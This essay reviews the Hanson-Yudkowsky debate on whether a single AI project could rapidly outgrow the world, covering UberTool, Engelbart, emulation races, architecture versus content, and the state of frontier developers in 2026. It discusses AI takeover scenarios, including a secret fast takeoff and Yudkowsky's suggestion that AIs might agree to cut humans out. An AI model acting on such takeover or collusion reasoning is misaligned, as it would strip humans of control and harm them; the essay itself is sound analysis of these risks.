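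## Whether one project can outgrow everyone else

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning how far a takeoff happens inside one project rather than across the whole economy. He could imagine the AI industry growing very quickly, but found it much harder to imagine one project leaving all the others behind. A project that grows faster overtakes the world only if its rivals fail to copy what makes it faster, so Hanson wanted to know why they would fail.

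### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the November exchange with UberTool, an imaginary company looking for investors. It has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

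The next day Hanson gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the most powerful invention of the century, a skilled team, and a good idea of what later software would look like. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up having displaced almost nothing. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

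Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the work. Cutting and pasting is quicker than retyping, but good arguments still come from a brain that no software could rewrite. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing went into operating the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. A small company also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive adds 0.5% to the total. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this limit by taking over more and more of the thinking the outside world had done for it.

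This account of Engelbart's failure is convincing, and it sets a demanding condition for a foom, that the project do most of the work behind its own progress. Thinking is only part of that work. As Yudkowsky noted, Engelbart would still have needed Intel for chips and an electric company for power. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to weaken this dependence, since an AI could use it to make its own parts and solar cells. Without nanotechnology, even a brilliant AI would need suppliers, which could also sell to its rivals.

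### What decides the size of a lead

In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November, Hanson listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead in developing a product, whether a lawnmower or an AI. Leads tend to be larger when winning one round helps a firm win the next, when the first firm to arrive can easily take something valuable, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. They tend to be smaller when firms need inputs from each other, when information leaks, or when shared standards make leaked information easier to use.

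Hanson thought that whether inventions leaked to others explained much of history. In his view, humans got so far ahead of other animals because chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions. People could copy farming and industry from one another, so the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He expected AI to follow the pattern of farming and industry.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested more. He gave the most weight to Hanson's "cumulative advantage", the benefit that past wins bring, and to a factor of his own, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed these two factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

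The speed of the loop matters because copying takes time. If a rival copies everything the leader does, but always a year late, the leader is twice as capable as the rival when capability doubles every year, and 4,096 times as capable when it doubles every month. Leaks therefore keep competitors close only if copying speeds up along with everything else. Hanson acknowledged this problem on 30 November, writing that the key issues came from a foom being so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". His own forecast of an economy that doubles every week to a month raises the same problem, though faster minds would presumably also copy faster.

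Secrecy would add to the delay. Hanson thought the world might notice a two-year foom in time to stop it, but Yudkowsky thought a project could keep it secret. Carl Shulman, a guest writer on the blog, had already pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He also mentioned the Manhattan Project, which kept its secrets from the Nazis better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism. That example supports Hanson's view at least as much as Shulman's, since even a wartime weapons project leaked to a serious rival.

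### Architecture and content

Hanson divided an AI system into its architecture, the few basic design choices that are hardest to change separately, and its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, developers who follow common standards can buy and share most improvements. One project would need a series of powerful architectural insights that the others lacked to outgrow the rest.

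Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million, which he considered "nowhere near enough". He estimated that the world has ten billion times the capacity of one person, so each of the twenty would have to make the system about 3.2 times as effective to take it from one person's level to the world's. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky put the number of insights needed at about ten in their live debate in 2011. Each of those would have to make the system about ten times as effective to cover the same gap.

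Hanson's years in AI research had not led him to expect such a series. He had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" and systems with too little content. He admired Cyc, for which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. New York works well because of a huge number of details that nobody fully understands, so he did not expect a flash of insight to suddenly produce a city far better than all the others.

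Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, because it is the ability to learn many things, not the knowledge of them. He wrote that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He thought Cyc understood even less than the chimpanzee.

He also expected improvements to stay inside the AI that made them. Two AIs with different designs would store knowledge in forms that the other couldn't use, and even two copies of one program would have trouble sharing what they had learned separately. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in a wide variety of styles and then settle on one. Developers who share a standard can build on each other's work, and those who stick to unusual designs tend to lose out.

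Yudkowsky had a second argument, which holds even if Hanson was right about sharing. AIs that kept level with one another could still leave humans behind, because nobody can install their improvements in a biological brain. He compared humanity to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. The AIs might then find it easy to agree to cut humans out. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people. This danger deserves as much attention as a foom, but it differs from the scenario in Hanson's post because no single computer takes over the world.

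### Hanson's rival scenario

"Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November, describes a race to copy a human brain into a computer, which nobody wins outright. Once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and eventually one produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of doing this, so he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

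The next task is to make emulations cheaper. The easy savings come first, then mostly many small improvements. When an emulation costs much less than the wages of the person it copies, the potential revenue tempts some project to start selling them, even at the risk of leaking its secrets. The winners end up far richer than Bill Gates, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson saw no way for any of them to get far enough ahead to take over the world, unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

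Shulman thought the leader would do better to copy its best and most loyal engineers millions of times and have the copies improve emulations than to sell. In his model, the amount of research done grows at a rate of h × e, where h is the project's hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. If e rises in proportion to the research done so far, ten times as much hardware makes research double ten times as fast. The outcome then depends heavily on who gets the most computers, and Shulman expected governments to seize the technology and supply the computers.

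Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion". Selling emulations makes a company rich but not better at finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can invest in the same research. That is a good answer if everyone can buy computers on an open market, but a much weaker one if one government controls a large share of them.

Yudkowsky joked, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and concluded that most fooms might be slow. Anyone who expected a fast one therefore needed, in his view, a positive argument for it.

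### The same dispute after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated locality live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that humans outcompete other animals because their architecture lets them develop all sorts of content. Hanson, who opposed the motion, imagined a group of people with better-designed brains in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had accumulated since language began. Both points are true, so the human example doesn't settle how much a better architecture would help a newcomer.

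After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson complained in a post that the book analysed the consequences of a foom at length but gave little argument for expecting one. In 2019 he argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that progress seldom comes in a few large pieces that one team could keep to itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that it is usually best to wait until a problem appears in substantial form before working on it, unless there are arguments for an exception.

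In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected steady growth because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". He still forecast that, after a transition of roughly a decade, the economy would jump to doubling every few months or faster. His view of locality had barely changed since 2008.

### Who predicted better

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop, but Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before brain emulations, that Cyc was a dead end, and that AI would be general. He had argued that nobody could easily build an AI with human-like ability in only a single field, such as biology research, because the same machinery would let it learn many other jobs. Today's leading models each use one underlying system for work in biology, law and programming.

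Hanson's claims about sharing have held up better. Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help nearly every developer. Ideas and training methods move between companies far more easily than a trained model's knowledge, which is harder to transfer than he suggested. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally requires the models to share a starting point, and companies still spend heavily to retrain new systems.

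Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky on the importance of content. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that an AI must inherit what people already know. But they absorb it through a general learning method, whereas Lenat's team entered facts by hand. Yudkowsky has pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson considered it weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

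Computing power is more important for locality. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. By 2011 Hanson was arguing that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". That fits the deep-learning boom that began the following year, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before. The approach that worked needed huge amounts of hardware, so a small team in a basement could not have used it, though nobody has shown that a human-level mind couldn't run on an old desktop.

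Yudkowsky thinks events went even further in his direction than he had argued, because such simple systems turned out to generalise so widely. He has conceded that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. He has also said he can imagine AI getting somewhat beyond human level through scale alone, without the recursive self-improvement he had thought necessary.

That assessment is fair for generality and speed, but it doesn't apply to locality. If progress comes from scale, any company that can afford the chips can follow, and a data center is much harder to hide than a clever program. Hanson's prediction of how AI would spread was more accurate than Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky better predicted what kind of AI would arrive.

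### The gaps between developers in 2026

No developer has yet left the others behind. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the front, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. This is much closer to the industry Hanson described than to one machine outgrowing everyone else.

The spread of reasoning models also supports his view, though less clearly. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got its speedup from them about a year after OpenAI did. The lead did not last, but a year is a long delay, and it could be decisive if AI made progress much faster.

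The best evidence on Yudkowsky's side is a November 2026 Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios also reported that some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so could use its best model for research while its rivals could not study or imitate the model's output. Comparisons of public models would then be a poor guide to who was ahead. Still, at least two companies hold such models, so neither has this advantage alone.

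Both also depend on other firms to make their chips, as Engelbart did. A company whose AI suddenly improved would still have to wait for new hardware from suppliers that also serve its competitors. It could get around this for a while by using its existing chips more efficiently, so the computers it already controls would be an important part of any lead.
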